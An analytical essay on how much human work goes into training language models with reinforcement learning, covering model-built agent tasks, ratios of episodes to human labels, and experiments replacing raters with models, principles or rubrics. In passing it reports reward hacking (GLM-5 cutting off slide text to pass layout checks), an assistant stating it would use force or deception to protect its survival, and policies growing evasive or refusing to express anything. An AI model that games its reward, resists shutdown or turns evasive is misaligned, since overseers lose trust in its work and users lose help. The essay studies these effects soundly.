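DeepSeek-V3.2's developers published unusually clear counts of the tasks they used to train agents, meaning models that act through tools over many steps. Their categories add up to 85,267 tasks, and Z.ai's report on GLM-5 gives rougher totals:

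| Tasks | Number | Source of the problem | Source of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, software repair | 24,667 | Bug reports and requests on GitHub | Tests from pull requests |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, web search | 50,275 | Mostly models | Mostly answers that models found and checked |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, problems solved by running code | 5,908 | The internet | Not described |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, general tasks | 4,417 | A model | Programs by the same model |
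| GLM-5, software engineering | Over 10,000 | Bug reports and requests from real projects | Tests from those projects |
| GLM-5, command-line work | Thousands | Models, from real examples or web pages | Tests by models |

Models therefore wrote the prompts for up to 54,692 of DeepSeek's tasks, or about 64%. For most of the others, DeepSeek collected bug reports and tests that people had written while maintaining their own software. Even for those tasks, a model set up the environment.

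DeepSeek's 4,417 general tasks relied least on people. A model built them in four steps:

1. Given a category such as travel planning, it collected information from the web and stored it in a database.
2. It wrote tools for looking things up, such as one that lists all the hotels in a city.
3. It wrote a simple task, a program that solved the task using only those tools, and another program that checked the solution. It revised the programs until the solution passed.
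4. It made the task harder and updated both programs, adding tools if necessary.

One of the resulting tasks is to plan a three-day trip starting from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurant meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, both restaurants must be rated at least 4.0, and the attraction ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. Finding a suitable combination takes a lot of searching, but checking one is quick. A plan with an 850-yuan hotel, meals for 180 and 150 yuan at restaurants rated 4.2 and 4.1, and a 100-yuan ticket meets the rules for that day, but the same plan with a 130-yuan ticket fails.

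DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks across 1,827 environments. This filter removes impossible tasks and some that are merely too hard, but not tasks with a faulty check. The same model wrote the request, the solution and the checking program, so if it misread the budget rule, it could have made the same mistake in both the solution and the check, and the solution would still have passed.

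Another way to check model-written problems is to see whether several solutions agree. For *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), researchers had a model rewrite maths problems as everyday scenarios and solve each one three times, then kept only the problems where all three answers matched. This removes many ambiguous problems, but a wrong answer still gets through if the model makes the same mistake each time.

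Z.ai's team used models to build command-line tasks. One model drafted tasks from real examples, another turned the drafts into working environments with tests, and a third inspected and repaired them using rubrics written by people. The rubrics covered whether the environment could be built reliably, whether the tests matched the task, and whether the model being trained could exploit a shortcut. People were now a step further from the outputs, writing the criteria that models used to judge graders.

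Repairing a task is harder than rewording it because a change to one part can require changes to others. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) treats a task as five connected parts: an instruction, data, a reference solution, tests and the environment where everything runs. If someone changed the hotel task so that guests also paid for the day of departure but left the old tests in place, every correct attempt would fail.

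By September 2026, DeepSeek was training its models to write better tasks, with the tasks' difficulty and correctness as the reward. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a sequence in which one model plans a coding task and its tests, another builds it, several attempt it, and another inspects both the task and the attempts. If the inspector finds a mistake or a way to cheat, another model repairs the task, which then goes through the checks again. DeepSeek used no new training algorithm for V4.1-Flash and attributes essentially all of the improvement to the larger scale, greater variety and better checking of its tasks and environments. It says its models' ability to build tasks is still "far from perfect".

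People still supplied some of the material for these tasks. DeepSeek's employees and outside partners used the latest model in their daily work and could choose to send back their sessions and feedback. Employees also reported cases where the model had failed, and software turned these into environments where the policy could practise the same kind of work. An employee who reports a bad answer is giving human feedback, as a rater does, but one report can now produce an environment that scores any number of attempts.

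Other developers start from something that people have made or checked. For *Micius-Flash* (2026), a model for engineering, experts reviewed realistic scenarios from the semiconductor industry, and software then expanded them into environments and tasks. For *IQuest-Q1* (2026), the developers built some coding tasks by inserting faults into an environment that had already passed their checks. They also used software to turn selected scientific documents into questions with reference answers.

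### The human work behind a reliable verifier

DeepSeek concluded from R1 that unlocking a model's reasoning ability requires "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier, and sufficient computational resources" rather than large-scale human annotation. R1-Zero is good evidence for this, because it learned to solve competition problems without human demonstrations. DeepSeek also avoided reward models for reasoning because the policy could learn to exploit them. It suspected that human examples would have limited the model, since people often leave out the steps in which they check and reconsider their work.

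Still, somebody has to produce the questions and the verifier. R1's developers could collect 26,000 maths questions because teachers and competition organisers had already written them and worked out the answers. Programmers had done the same for the bug fixes. DeepSeek needed few new annotations partly because it chose subjects where people had been writing checkable problems for decades. It later acknowledged in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* that building good training tasks had traditionally taken "substantial manual effort".

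These positions are compatible. DeepSeek was right that people didn't need to rate the policy's attempts, because one answer key can score all 16 attempts at a question and any later ones. But somebody has to find the right answer first, which can take far longer than choosing between two summaries, so counting only new annotations understates the human work.

Existing questions may also become less useful as models improve, since a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question it always gets right. *GLM-5* reports that Z.ai looked for maths and science questions that its previous model rarely or never solved but stronger models could. The company used public datasets and also worked with outside annotation vendors to develop questions, some of them designed to require tools. This suggests that the public datasets weren't enough, at least for the hardest questions.

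Some work that once seemed too difficult to check has since become trainable. DeepSeek excluded proofs from R1's data in early 2025. That December, *DeepSeek-V3.2* reported that a variant of the model trained with additional techniques for proofs had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. So the lack of a good verifier for a task today is weak evidence that the task will always need human raters.

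Writing is harder to grade because there is no reference answer to compare a story or a letter with. DeepSeek said in the R1 report that it was hard to build a dependable reward for such tasks. It had human annotators create examples for the model to imitate, and it limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps to reduce the risk of reward hacking.

By the time of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek had replaced the conventional reward model with rubrics for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy itself acted as the judge and was also trained to judge better. DeepSeek says this required "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but gives no number in that description. The method reduces the amount of human rating, but good writing still can't be verified the way a sum can. The grader is still an LLM judge applying criteria, with the weaknesses that rubric grading has elsewhere.

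Z.ai also kept people involved in this part of training by adding answers from human experts, as examples of style and quality, to its combination of fixed rules, reward models and LLM judges. Its team had noticed that training only on a model's own outputs tended to make its writing wordy and formulaic. It is much harder to write rules covering everything that makes prose sound mechanical than to write one against a single stock phrase.

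Programs can check some matters of taste. To train GLM-5 to make presentation slides, the same team wrote rules for fonts, colours and spacing, measured the size and position of each element on the finished page, and looked for unusual areas of blank space. The model learned to satisfy the measurements without improving the slides, for example by cutting off text that didn't fit, and the team had to close these loopholes. The share of pages with the correct proportions rose from 40% to 92%. To find out whether the slides were better, Z.ai asked people to compare them with slides from an earlier model, GLM-4.5. GLM-5's slides won 67.5% of the time.

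## Human labels counted against reinforcement learning episodes

Dividing the number of reinforcement learning episodes by the number of human labels gives a partial measure of how far people have stepped back from rating. Several reports include both numbers. The ratio depends heavily on what counts as a label, and a rising ratio doesn't necessarily mean that people are rating less.

### Seven training runs

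Few reports print an episode total. Most give the number of training steps $S$, the number of prompts per step $P$ and the number of attempts per prompt $G$, and the total is the product:

$$E = S \times P \times G$$

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero, the experiment in which DeepSeek used only rewards computed by programs, trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. That makes 512 attempts per step and 5,324,800 in all. DeepSeek defines a step as a single update of the policy, which supports this total. It generated 8,192 attempts at a time and split them into 16 batches, so counting each round of generation as a step would give 85 million attempts instead.

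Three papers give the figures needed for the same calculation. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) trained a small model on maths questions, with 128 questions per step and eight attempts at each, and used the version from step 460. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which studied how models learn to use tools, trained for 500 steps of 256 questions, with five attempts at each. *GCPO* (2026) ran smaller experiments, including one with only 147 programming problems. That one could last up to 120 steps of 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each.

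| Run | Year | Human labels behind the reward | Episodes | Episodes per label | What scored the episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, one Atari game | 2017 | 5,500 comparisons | 50 million timesteps in one continuous episode | 9,091 timesteps | Reward model |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | 2020 | 64,832 comparisons | 1,000,000 | 15.4 | Reward model |
| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | 2022 | 33,207 ranking tasks | 256,000 | 7.7 | Reward model |
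| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero only | 2025 | 0 | 5,324,800 | No ratio | Answer keys, tests and a format check |
| *Knowing When to Ask* | 2026 | 0 | 640,000 | No ratio | Exact match with an answer |
| *What RL Brings to Reasoning* | 2026 | 0 | 471,040 | No ratio | Answer key |
| *GCPO*, programming problems | 2026 | 0 | Up to 61,440 | No ratio | Unit tests |

The Atari row counts timesteps instead of episodes because each run was one continuous episode. Christiano and colleagues had removed the signals that normally end a game so that the policy couldn't learn from them. In each comparison, a person saw two clips of 25 timesteps, so 5,500 comparisons covered at most 275,000 timesteps, or 0.55% of the run. At 15 timesteps per second, people watched about five hours of play out of more than 900. This matches the team's own figure of less than 1%. The team also planned to collect labels fastest at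 the start and slow to about half the initial rate after 5 million frames, so the number of timesteps per label rose during a run.

Among the language models, the ratio of episodes to labelling tasks halved between 2020 and 2022. InstructGPT's run had about a quarter as many episodes as Stiennon and colleagues', but about half as many labelling tasks.

After that, the runs use no human ratings, so the ratio is undefined. R1-Zero had so many episodes that rating them all, at one per minute, would have taken about 89,000 hours, or 44 years of full-time work for one person. But all three 2026 runs were shorter than the summarising run of 2020, so the zeros in the table reflect the choice of grader more than the scale of training. The 2026 runs were research experiments, and their length is a poor guide to how long developers train their main products.

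Multiplying steps by batch size can also undercount attempts. *Olmo 3* discarded groups in which every attempt got the same score, since GRPO learns nothing from them, and generated more attempts until the batch was full. If half the groups were discarded, filling a batch of 512 would take about 1,024 attempts, all of them scored by a grader. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* didn't refill its batches, so 471,040 is the number of attempts the model made by step 460.

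### One dataset, several ratios

InstructGPT's figure of about 8 episodes per label treats one ranking task as one label. The same work gives very different ratios in other units:

| Unit of human work | Number in the training data | Episodes per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking task | 33,207 | 7.7 |
| Output seen | 132,828 to 298,863 | 1.9 to 0.9 |
| Preference label | 199,242 to 1,195,452 | 1.3 to 0.2 |

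The ranges are wide because Ouyang and colleagues report only that each task had four to nine responses, not the average. The label counts are slightly too high because the team dropped ties. Even so, contractors read roughly as many outputs as the policy later produced in training, and there may have been several preference labels for every episode.

That doesn't mean people checked the policy's work, since most of the outputs they ranked came from earlier models trained only by imitation.

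For the summarising experiments, Stiennon and colleagues list which models or people wrote the summaries in each batch of comparisons. The entries for the final reward models add up to 64,709 labels, slightly fewer than the total in the table. In 28,242 of these comparisons, one summary was the human-written reference. Raters therefore saw about 101,000 summaries written by models, and the policy went through about ten reinforcement learning episodes for each of them.

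Only about 23,000 of those summaries, or 23%, came from policies trained with reinforcement learning. None came from the final policies, because the final reward models had to be trained on the labels first. People later read the final policies' summaries to evaluate them, but no human judgments of the million attempts went into the reward. In 2017, by contrast, the 0.55% that people watched came from the same run they were training. A policy can therefore have few training episodes per label even if people labelled none of those episodes.

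The ratio also depends on how many training runs are counted. OpenAI trained InstructGPT policies in three sizes for 256,000 episodes each, and the same reward model scored them all. Counting one run per size gives 768,000 episodes, or 23 per ranking task. Contractors also ranked outputs for 17,887 prompts that the team held back to test the reward model, and including those lowers the figure to 15. Both 0.2 episodes per label and 23 episodes per ranking task are accurate figures for InstructGPT, but the first makes it look labour-intensive and the second makes it look the opposite.

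### How often one answer key is used

R1-Zero had no preference labels, but the reuse of its answer keys and tests is easy to calculate. Each time training reached a question, the policy attempted it 16 times, and DeepSeek reports 1.6 passes through the questions:

$$16 \times 1.6 = 25.6$$

An average answer key therefore graded about 26 outputs.

The number of keys is less certain. At 32 questions per step, 10,400 steps used 332,800 questions, counting repeats. Over 1.6 passes through the question set, that implies about 208,000 different questions. But DeepSeek's table of training prompts lists only 80,000 for reasoning, and the accompanying text adds 8,000 bug fixes. The total of 88,000 is less than half the number implied by the step count.

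With 80,000 questions, the run would have made about 4.2 passes and used each key to grade 67 outputs; with 88,000, it would have made 3.8 passes and used each key for 61. The table may describe a different selection of questions from the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The number of questions doesn't affect the total of 5.3 million episodes, which comes only from the steps and the batch size, but the number of outputs graded per key could be more than twice 26.

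Other runs vary much more. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* took its questions from a public set of about 17,000. By step 460, the policy had gone through the set about 3.5 times, with eight attempts at each question per pass, so each answer key had graded about 28 outputs. *Knowing When to Ask* had 170,000 questions and used 128,000 of them once, so each key it used graded five outputs. The researchers considered this normal practice, arguing that noise in the updates, not a shortage of questions, limits how much a model learns from each prompt. At the other extreme, the programming experiment in *GCPO* used each of its 147 problems about 26 times if it ran for all 120 steps, so each set of tests graded about 418 programs.

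A training run can produce more episodes from the same human work if the model makes more attempts at each question or goes through the questions more times.

These reuse figures are not directly comparable with episodes per preference label. An answer key grades only attempts at its own question, whereas a preference label slightly influences the score of every episode through the reward model trained on it. In that sense, each of InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings contributed to 256,000 scores, while an average R1-Zero key contributed to about 26. However, a correct answer key remains equally reliable throughout training, while a preference label's influence becomes less trustworthy as the policy's outputs move away from the ones people compared.

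The second stage of reinforcement learning for R1 lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used reward models only in the last 400, because longer training against them risked reward hacking. If the batch size stayed at 512, the reward models scored at most 204,800 episodes, and probably fewer, since the batches also contained questions with answer keys. DeepSeek had trained the two reward models on 172,000 labels, 66,000 of them comparisons made by a model, so there were at most 1.2 episodes per label. The reliability of the reward models, rather than the price of labels, limited the number of episodes, since DeepSeek could generate comparisons cheaply. I expect the same limit applies to other developers, but R1 is only one case.

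### More episodes or fewer labels

Suppose a developer collects 100,000 labels and runs a million episodes, a ratio of 10 episodes per label. The ratio rises to 50 if the developer runs 5 million episodes with the same labels, although people do just as much rating. It also rises to 50 if the developer runs a million episodes with only 20,000 labels, in which case people do less rating.

Published label totals increased in the year after InstructGPT, so they don't show a general fall. Llama 2's total in 2023 was 1,418,091 comparisons, 43 times InstructGPT's 33,207 ranking tasks, but each ranking task yields several comparisons. Counting comparisons for both, the increase is between 1.2 and 7 times.

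The best evidence for later years comes from OpenAI. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the company's reward models as trained on "millions of human preference judgments". They had little reason to exaggerate, since the figure is background to a method for working out what a reward model rewards. If it is right, OpenAI was still using at least as many judgements as Meta had in 2023, and far more than it had used for InstructGPT.

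But the statement may refer to one reward model or several. It may also include judgements that OpenAI had collected over many years, so it doesn't show how many new ones the company collects. People could be making fewer comparisons each year while the total keeps growing. The statement also doesn't identify the raters. One group whose preferences Sodhi and colleagues studied resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, so some of the judgements may come from users rather than paid contractors.

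Developers can reuse human labels to train later models, as Nvidia did with its open models. The reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) learned partly from HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and partly from votes by visitors to LMArena, a website where people compare models' answers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the same collection, so its developers didn't need anyone to rate anything new for that dataset. Counting the labels once for each model would double the apparent amount of human work.

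Some developers have dropped preference labels from reinforcement learning. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), every prompt in that model's training data had a clear check that a program could perform, so the developers saw no need for a reward model, whose errors might have swamped the useful signal. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia used verifiable rewards in most of the reinforcement learning but kept a separate final stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with users.

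The evidence for growth in reinforcement learning episodes is clearer, but it comes from few models. R1-Zero had 21 times as many episodes as an InstructGPT run. Nvidia's batches have also grown, from 2,048 attempts per step for Nemotron 3 Nano to 8,192 for the larger model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), assuming that both reports count batches in attempts. At 8,192 attempts per step, a run passes InstructGPT's total of 256,000 episodes in its 32nd step and R1-Zero's total after 650 steps.

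Most likely, the number of episodes has grown faster than the number of labels at large developers, while labels have disappeared from particular runs where a program can do the grading. This is an inference from different companies at different times. Testing it properly would require both counts from the same developer before and after it adopted verifiers. OpenAI's 2020 and 2022 reports each give both counts, but they were published before verifiers became common in this kind of training.

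### Unequal labels and unequal episodes

The work behind a label varies widely, from spending a few seconds on an Atari comparison to ranking up to nine written responses for InstructGPT.

Labels also differ in how much information they contain. A choice between two outputs contains at most one bit, as does the answer to a yes/no question. Nine responses can be ranked in $9! = 362{,}880$ orders, so a full ranking contains at most $\log_2 362{,}880 \approx 18.5$ bits. The 36 preference labels it produces therefore contain no more information than 19 separate comparisons could. A ranking of four responses produces 6 labels, which contain at most 4.6 bits.

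Who gives the labels also matters. Sodhi and colleagues studied two reward models, one trained on the choices of people similar to ChatGPT users and the other on the choices of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. For each reward model, they searched for written rubrics that would lead an LLM judge to make the same choices. The best rubrics for the first group favoured concrete, confident answers, even with minor inaccuracies. Those for the experts put more weight on accuracy and on following instructions exactly. Part of the difference may come from the prompts and answers that each group saw. Still, a thousand labels from one group would train a model towards different behaviour than a thousand from the other, yet both count equally in a ratio of labels to episodes.

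Counting only ratings leaves out a growing kind of human work. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes five training runs at the data vendor Surge AI. For one, experts wrote requests for changes to real software, and hidden tests graded the results. For others, experts wrote rubrics or worked out the right reading of a professional chart. None of the rewards used a human rating of the policy's attempts, so all five runs would have a zero in the label column, like R1-Zero. But Surge's experts had to build the tasks, whereas DeepSeek could collect many of its questions from existing exams and competitions.

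Episodes also vary in size. Summaries in the 2020 experiments were at most 48 tokens long. In the run for *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the median attempt grew during training from 521 tokens to 3,917, about 80 times the 48-token maximum. Nemotron 3 Ultra's software engineering training allowed up to 200 turns per episode.

*AgentCPM-Report* (2026), on training a model to write research reports, gives a rough idea of how this affects training time. The developers first trained the model on single steps of the work, running about 12,800 short episodes in two days. They then trained it on the whole process, and about 1,600 episodes took four days on the same eight processors. An episode that produced a full report therefore took about 16 times as long. In the robotics project *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), the reported model had trained on only 2,304 episodes by the end of its sixth round, but the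 researchers selected 26,052 separate responses from them for training. The run is therefore about eleven times larger when counted in responses rather than episodes.

Some recent training barely fits the definition of an episode. After reinforcement learning, Nvidia had Nemotron 3 Ultra attempt each prompt once, and specialised teacher models scored every token by comparing the probability they would have given it with the probability Nemotron gave it. The model still learned from its own attempts, but each attempt received thousands of scores instead of one reward.

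Even a rough ratio can't be calculated for the most widely used models. OpenAI published both figures for InstructGPT, but Sodhi and colleagues give only "millions" of judgements and no number of episodes. OpenAI's statement is compatible with 3 million judgements and a training run of either 30 million or 3 billion episodes. The ratio would be 10 in the first case, lower than for the summarising model of 2020, and 1,000 in the second.

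## Experiments that swap one kind of human input for another

Label counts don't show whether a rubric or a constitution can do a rater's job, so researchers test this by training the same model several times and trying to change only one thing each time: the rater, the principles, the criteria or the judge. Few experiments manage to isolate a single change, and only some have people judge which model turned out better.

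### A model in place of the rater

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses preference labels from a model, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses labels from people. Anthropic's Constitutional AI used RLAIF for harm labels in 2022, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compared the two methods directly. The 2023 paper's instructions for judging summaries define a good summary as a shorter text that keeps the essence of the original and serves the same purpose, then define coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. OpenAI's raters had worked from a similar list in 2020, so a comparison on this task mainly changes who applies the criteria.

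*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in experiments of this kind, RLAIF can match or even beat RLHF in the opinion of human raters. The model's labels could be as useful as people's without always agreeing with them, since human raters often disagree with one another. Summarising is also a favourable case for RLAIF because its criteria fit in a few paragraphs.

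At Anthropic, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, trained policies on a mixture of human and model labels. They took a partly trained assistant with 175 billion parameters and continued its training in three versions, using the same prompts but different reward models:

| Version | Labels from a model | Labels from people |
|---|---|---|
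| General principles only | 97,706 comparisons, choosing what is best for humanity | None |
| General principles, mixed | The same 97,706 | 97,706 comparisons for helpfulness |
| Principles from 2022, mixed | 97,706 comparisons for harm | 97,706 comparisons for helpfulness |

Crowdworkers then talked to the assistants and chose between their replies. The version without human labels became steadily less helpful. After about 250 steps it also grew evasive, which eventually lowered its harmlessness score because the researchers had told crowdworkers to penalise evasion when both replies were harmless. The mixed version with the same principles became more helpful and more harmless.

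This shows that the reward model needed examples of helpfulness, but not that people had to label them. The team never tried having a model make the helpfulness comparisons too.

### One principle in place of many

The two mixed versions differ mainly in their principles, so comparing them shows what happens when people write less. The 2022 constitution had 16 principles for choosing between answers, many of them about particular harms. The general constitution had nine variations on a single idea, such as choosing the answer that someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. Crowdworkers found the assistant with the general principles about as helpful as the other assistant and nearly as harmless.

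An assistant trained only on human ratings for helpfulness sometimes said that it would use force or deception to protect something essential to its survival. Raters had not caught such statements, so Kundu and colleagues tried to discourage them with written principles. They chose five traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation, and wrote four principles against each.

The researchers then ran a more controlled comparison than the one between the assistants. They trained two reward models on the same questions and the same pairs of answers, changing only the principles used to label them. They tested both models on nine sets of about 1,000 questions, where each question had a harmless answer and at least one risky one. For some traits, the general principles worked almost as well as the specific ones. The general principles worked worst on an AI's insistence on its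 own identity, where the reward model trained with them preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. The researchers suggest that this trait is less connected to what is good for humanity.

The general principles seemed to work only with the largest reward model. Reward models with 6.4 to 52 billion parameters did much worse, although they were trained on the same labels. So the labels contained the distinction, but the smaller models couldn't learn it.

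A reward model trained on the general principles and a broad set of questions also picked the less harmful of two responses more accurately than one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The test used 500 pairs on which four crowdworkers had agreed. Because people supplied the correct answers, this is better evidence for the general principles than a score from another model would be.

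The evidence on stated desires is weaker. The team used a reward model trained against the five traits to score the policies' replies to 65 questions, and both policies with general principles did well. They also chose fewer power-seeking answers on separate multiple-choice tests. But on another large set of questions about beliefs, desires and personality, these policies answered "no" to nearly everything, including statements on immigration. They had learned to avoid expressing any preferences, which also lowers a score for wanting power.

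Writing one principle instead of many saves very little human work, since even the long list is short. The more important effect is to change who decides what counts as harm. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a short constitution leaves value judgements to a model whose reasoning people can't inspect, and they found that detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

### A rubric in place of a single score

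*Rubrics as Rewards* tested the opposite change, from a general judgement to many specific ones. For each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o or o3-mini read a reference answer and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each prompt 16 times. GPT-4o-mini then used the rubric to score each attempt from 1 to 10. In the baseline, the same judge scored attempts on the same scale without a rubric.

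Rubrics raised scores relative to that baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of physician-written health rubrics, and by up to 7% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Using one list of generic criteria for all prompts did worse than using rubrics for individual prompts.

The baseline was a model's rating, not a person's, so the 31% doesn't show that rubrics beat human raters. Nor does all of it come from having criteria, because the rubric writer had seen a reference answer and the baseline judge hadn't. A further experiment separates the two. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, with these scores:

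| Training signal | Without reference answers | With reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| One score, no rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer helped almost as much as giving it a rubric, and using both worked best. Imitating expert answers gave only 20.4%. So for this policy, an expert's answer was much more useful as a source of grading criteria than as an example to imitate.

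Removing the labels that weighted rubric items as essential, important or optional did not lower the score, which was 38.8% without them and 37.2% with the full rubrics. Leaving out the items about common mistakes made no difference. The researchers suspect that a model is poor at predicting which mistakes will matter, a task that often needs human experience. Keeping only the essential items lowered the score to 34.9%, so the number of things the judge checked seems to have mattered more than their weights.

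### Human-written and model-written rubrics

The same HealthBench experiment included the physicians' own rubrics. Training on them gave 34.8%, slightly below the 35.9% from model-written rubrics with reference answers and above the 32.0% from model-written rubrics without reference answers. The physicians' rubrics had an advantage because the test used rubrics from the same collection.

I would not read much into a gap of 1.1 points. The results for o3-mini rubrics with reference answers were 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another, so differences between runs or settings can be just as large. The result suggests that physicians' rubrics and a model's rubrics work about equally well when the model has a good answer to work from.

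Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, found a clearer advantage for people. Their annotators and experts wrote 49,082 criteria for 3,364 training prompts, ranging from everyday requests to problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. For comparison, o3-mini wrote rubrics for the same prompts. The policy was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and these are some of the results:

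| Test | Human-written rubrics | Model-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday prompts, human-written test rubrics | 61.0 | 58.8 |
| Expert prompts, human-written test rubrics | 39.2 | 37.1 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 46.4 | 39.5 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.0 | 28.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, accuracy | 36.2 | 36.6 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 79.9 | 79.2 |

Human-written rubrics won on seven of nine measures, including three that the table leaves out. But four of those seven used the team's own test prompts, whose rubrics came from the same annotation project as the training rubrics. The human-written rubrics' seven-point lead on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares answers to general instructions, disappears after adjusting for answer length, so they may have encouraged longer answers rather than better ones.

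The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Rezaei and colleagues do not mention giving o3-mini reference answers, and the model-written rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* also performed worse than the physicians' rubrics when the model had no reference answers. A person who writes a rubric contributes both knowledge of the right answer and skill in writing criteria, and a reference answer can supply much of that knowledge.

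### Criteria for the best answers

Even good rubrics miss some differences in quality between answers. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a chemistry question whose rubric rewards one fact, that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. An answer that states this fact gets full marks whether it also adds useful information or irrelevant details.

Their remedy is to compare answers during training. At each step, o3-mini reads eight pairs of answers to a prompt. One answer in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from an earlier version. It lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into about eight new criteria. The mathematical case for this is a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can misdirect training:

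$$\|g_U-g_R\|_2\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2\big]}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

Here $g_U$ is the update that a complete rubric would produce, $g_R$ is the update from the actual rubric, and $\|w_I\|_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria. The square root measures how sensitive the policy's outputs are to changes in its parameters. If the missing criteria are worth 3 points and the model finds one worth 1, the bound falls by a third. The actual error may fall by less, and adding a criterion that doesn't belong in the rubric can increase it.

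When o3-mini compared pairs of answers to find criteria to add to the human-written rubrics, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%, or from 28.0% to 30.4% after adjusting for length. When it saw one answer at a time, the unadjusted win rate reached only 48.1%. Comparing answers seems to help models find criteria, much as it helps people rate consistently.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a rubric should above all separate excellent answers from merely good ones. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, so errors among those answers have the largest effect. Suppose $u$ is the score a grader gives, as a percentile among the untrained policy's answers, and $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true percentile of an answer with that score. The trained policy's chance of beating an untrained answer is then

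$$\text{win rate}=\int_0^1 w(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du,\qquad w(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

where $w(u)$ is the weight on score $u$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty. The weight grows exponentially with the score, so high scores have most of the influence. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the top tenth of scores carries 63% of the total weight, and the entire bottom half carries less than 1%.

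A perfect grader would give a win rate of 90% at this setting. If the grader ranked the worse half of the answers in reverse order, the win rate would fall only to 89.8%. If it reversed the better half instead, the win rate would fall to about 60%. These figures assume that the grader's scores are spread in the same way as true quality and that training reaches the best possible policy, but the basic point, that errors in ranking the better answers matter more, doesn't depend on the exact figures.

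To apply the argument, the team had GPT-4.1 write a first rubric for each prompt. It then compared pairs of answers from other models and revised the rubric to tell them apart. The policy was Qwen3-8B-Base. For health prompts, its win rate against Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size, depended on the answers used for the revision:

| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, from the prompt only | 21.7% | 0.300 |
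| Revised with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Revised with one pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Revised with four pairs from the stronger model | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Revised with four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

In one case, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms had tied. The revised rubric broke the tie by requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer mentioned.

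This fits the theory, but it has another possible explanation. Answers from a stronger model contain better medical information, and some of it ends up in the rubric. The policy might improve because the rubric contains this information, whether or not the rubric ranks the top answers more accurately.

The rubrics still ranked good answers poorly. On pairs of good answers, the first-draft rubrics picked the one GPT-4.1 preferred 40.3% of the time, and the best revised version did so 49.2% of the time. Ties counted as wrong, so random guessing isn't a fair comparison, but a rubric that ties two answers provides no training signal in favor of the better one. A person who can see both answers can still help here. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so the win rates measure how well the policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. HealthBench is a partial check because physicians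 wrote its criteria.

### Changing the judge and keeping the rubric

Training with a rubric requires a judge to apply it. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards* with five different judges. The resulting policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on the English part of HealthBench, compared with 0.257 before training. The difference between the highest and lowest of these scores was about as large as the gain from training with the least effective judge.

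No judge was best at everything. The policy trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 came a close second on HealthBench and last on GPQA Diamond. Training with some judges also made answers longer. After training with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 97% of the policy's answers reached a limit of about 4,000 characters, compared with 4% before training. When the researchers enforced that limit, this policy scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266, but with room for longer answers it scored 0.322, well above the untrained model.

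The team then combined two judges. Ignoring attempts on which the judges strongly disagreed worked better than using the better judge alone, but averaging their scores did not. The best combination, which also gave more weight to confident ratings, reached 0.364. But the method was sensitive to the cut-off for disagreement. In one set of tests, the chosen cut-off scored 0.330, while slightly stricter and looser ones scored 0.301 and 0.273, both below the 0.314 without a cut-off. The researchers warn that ignoring disagreements could discard cases in which one judge has correctly flagged a safety problem.

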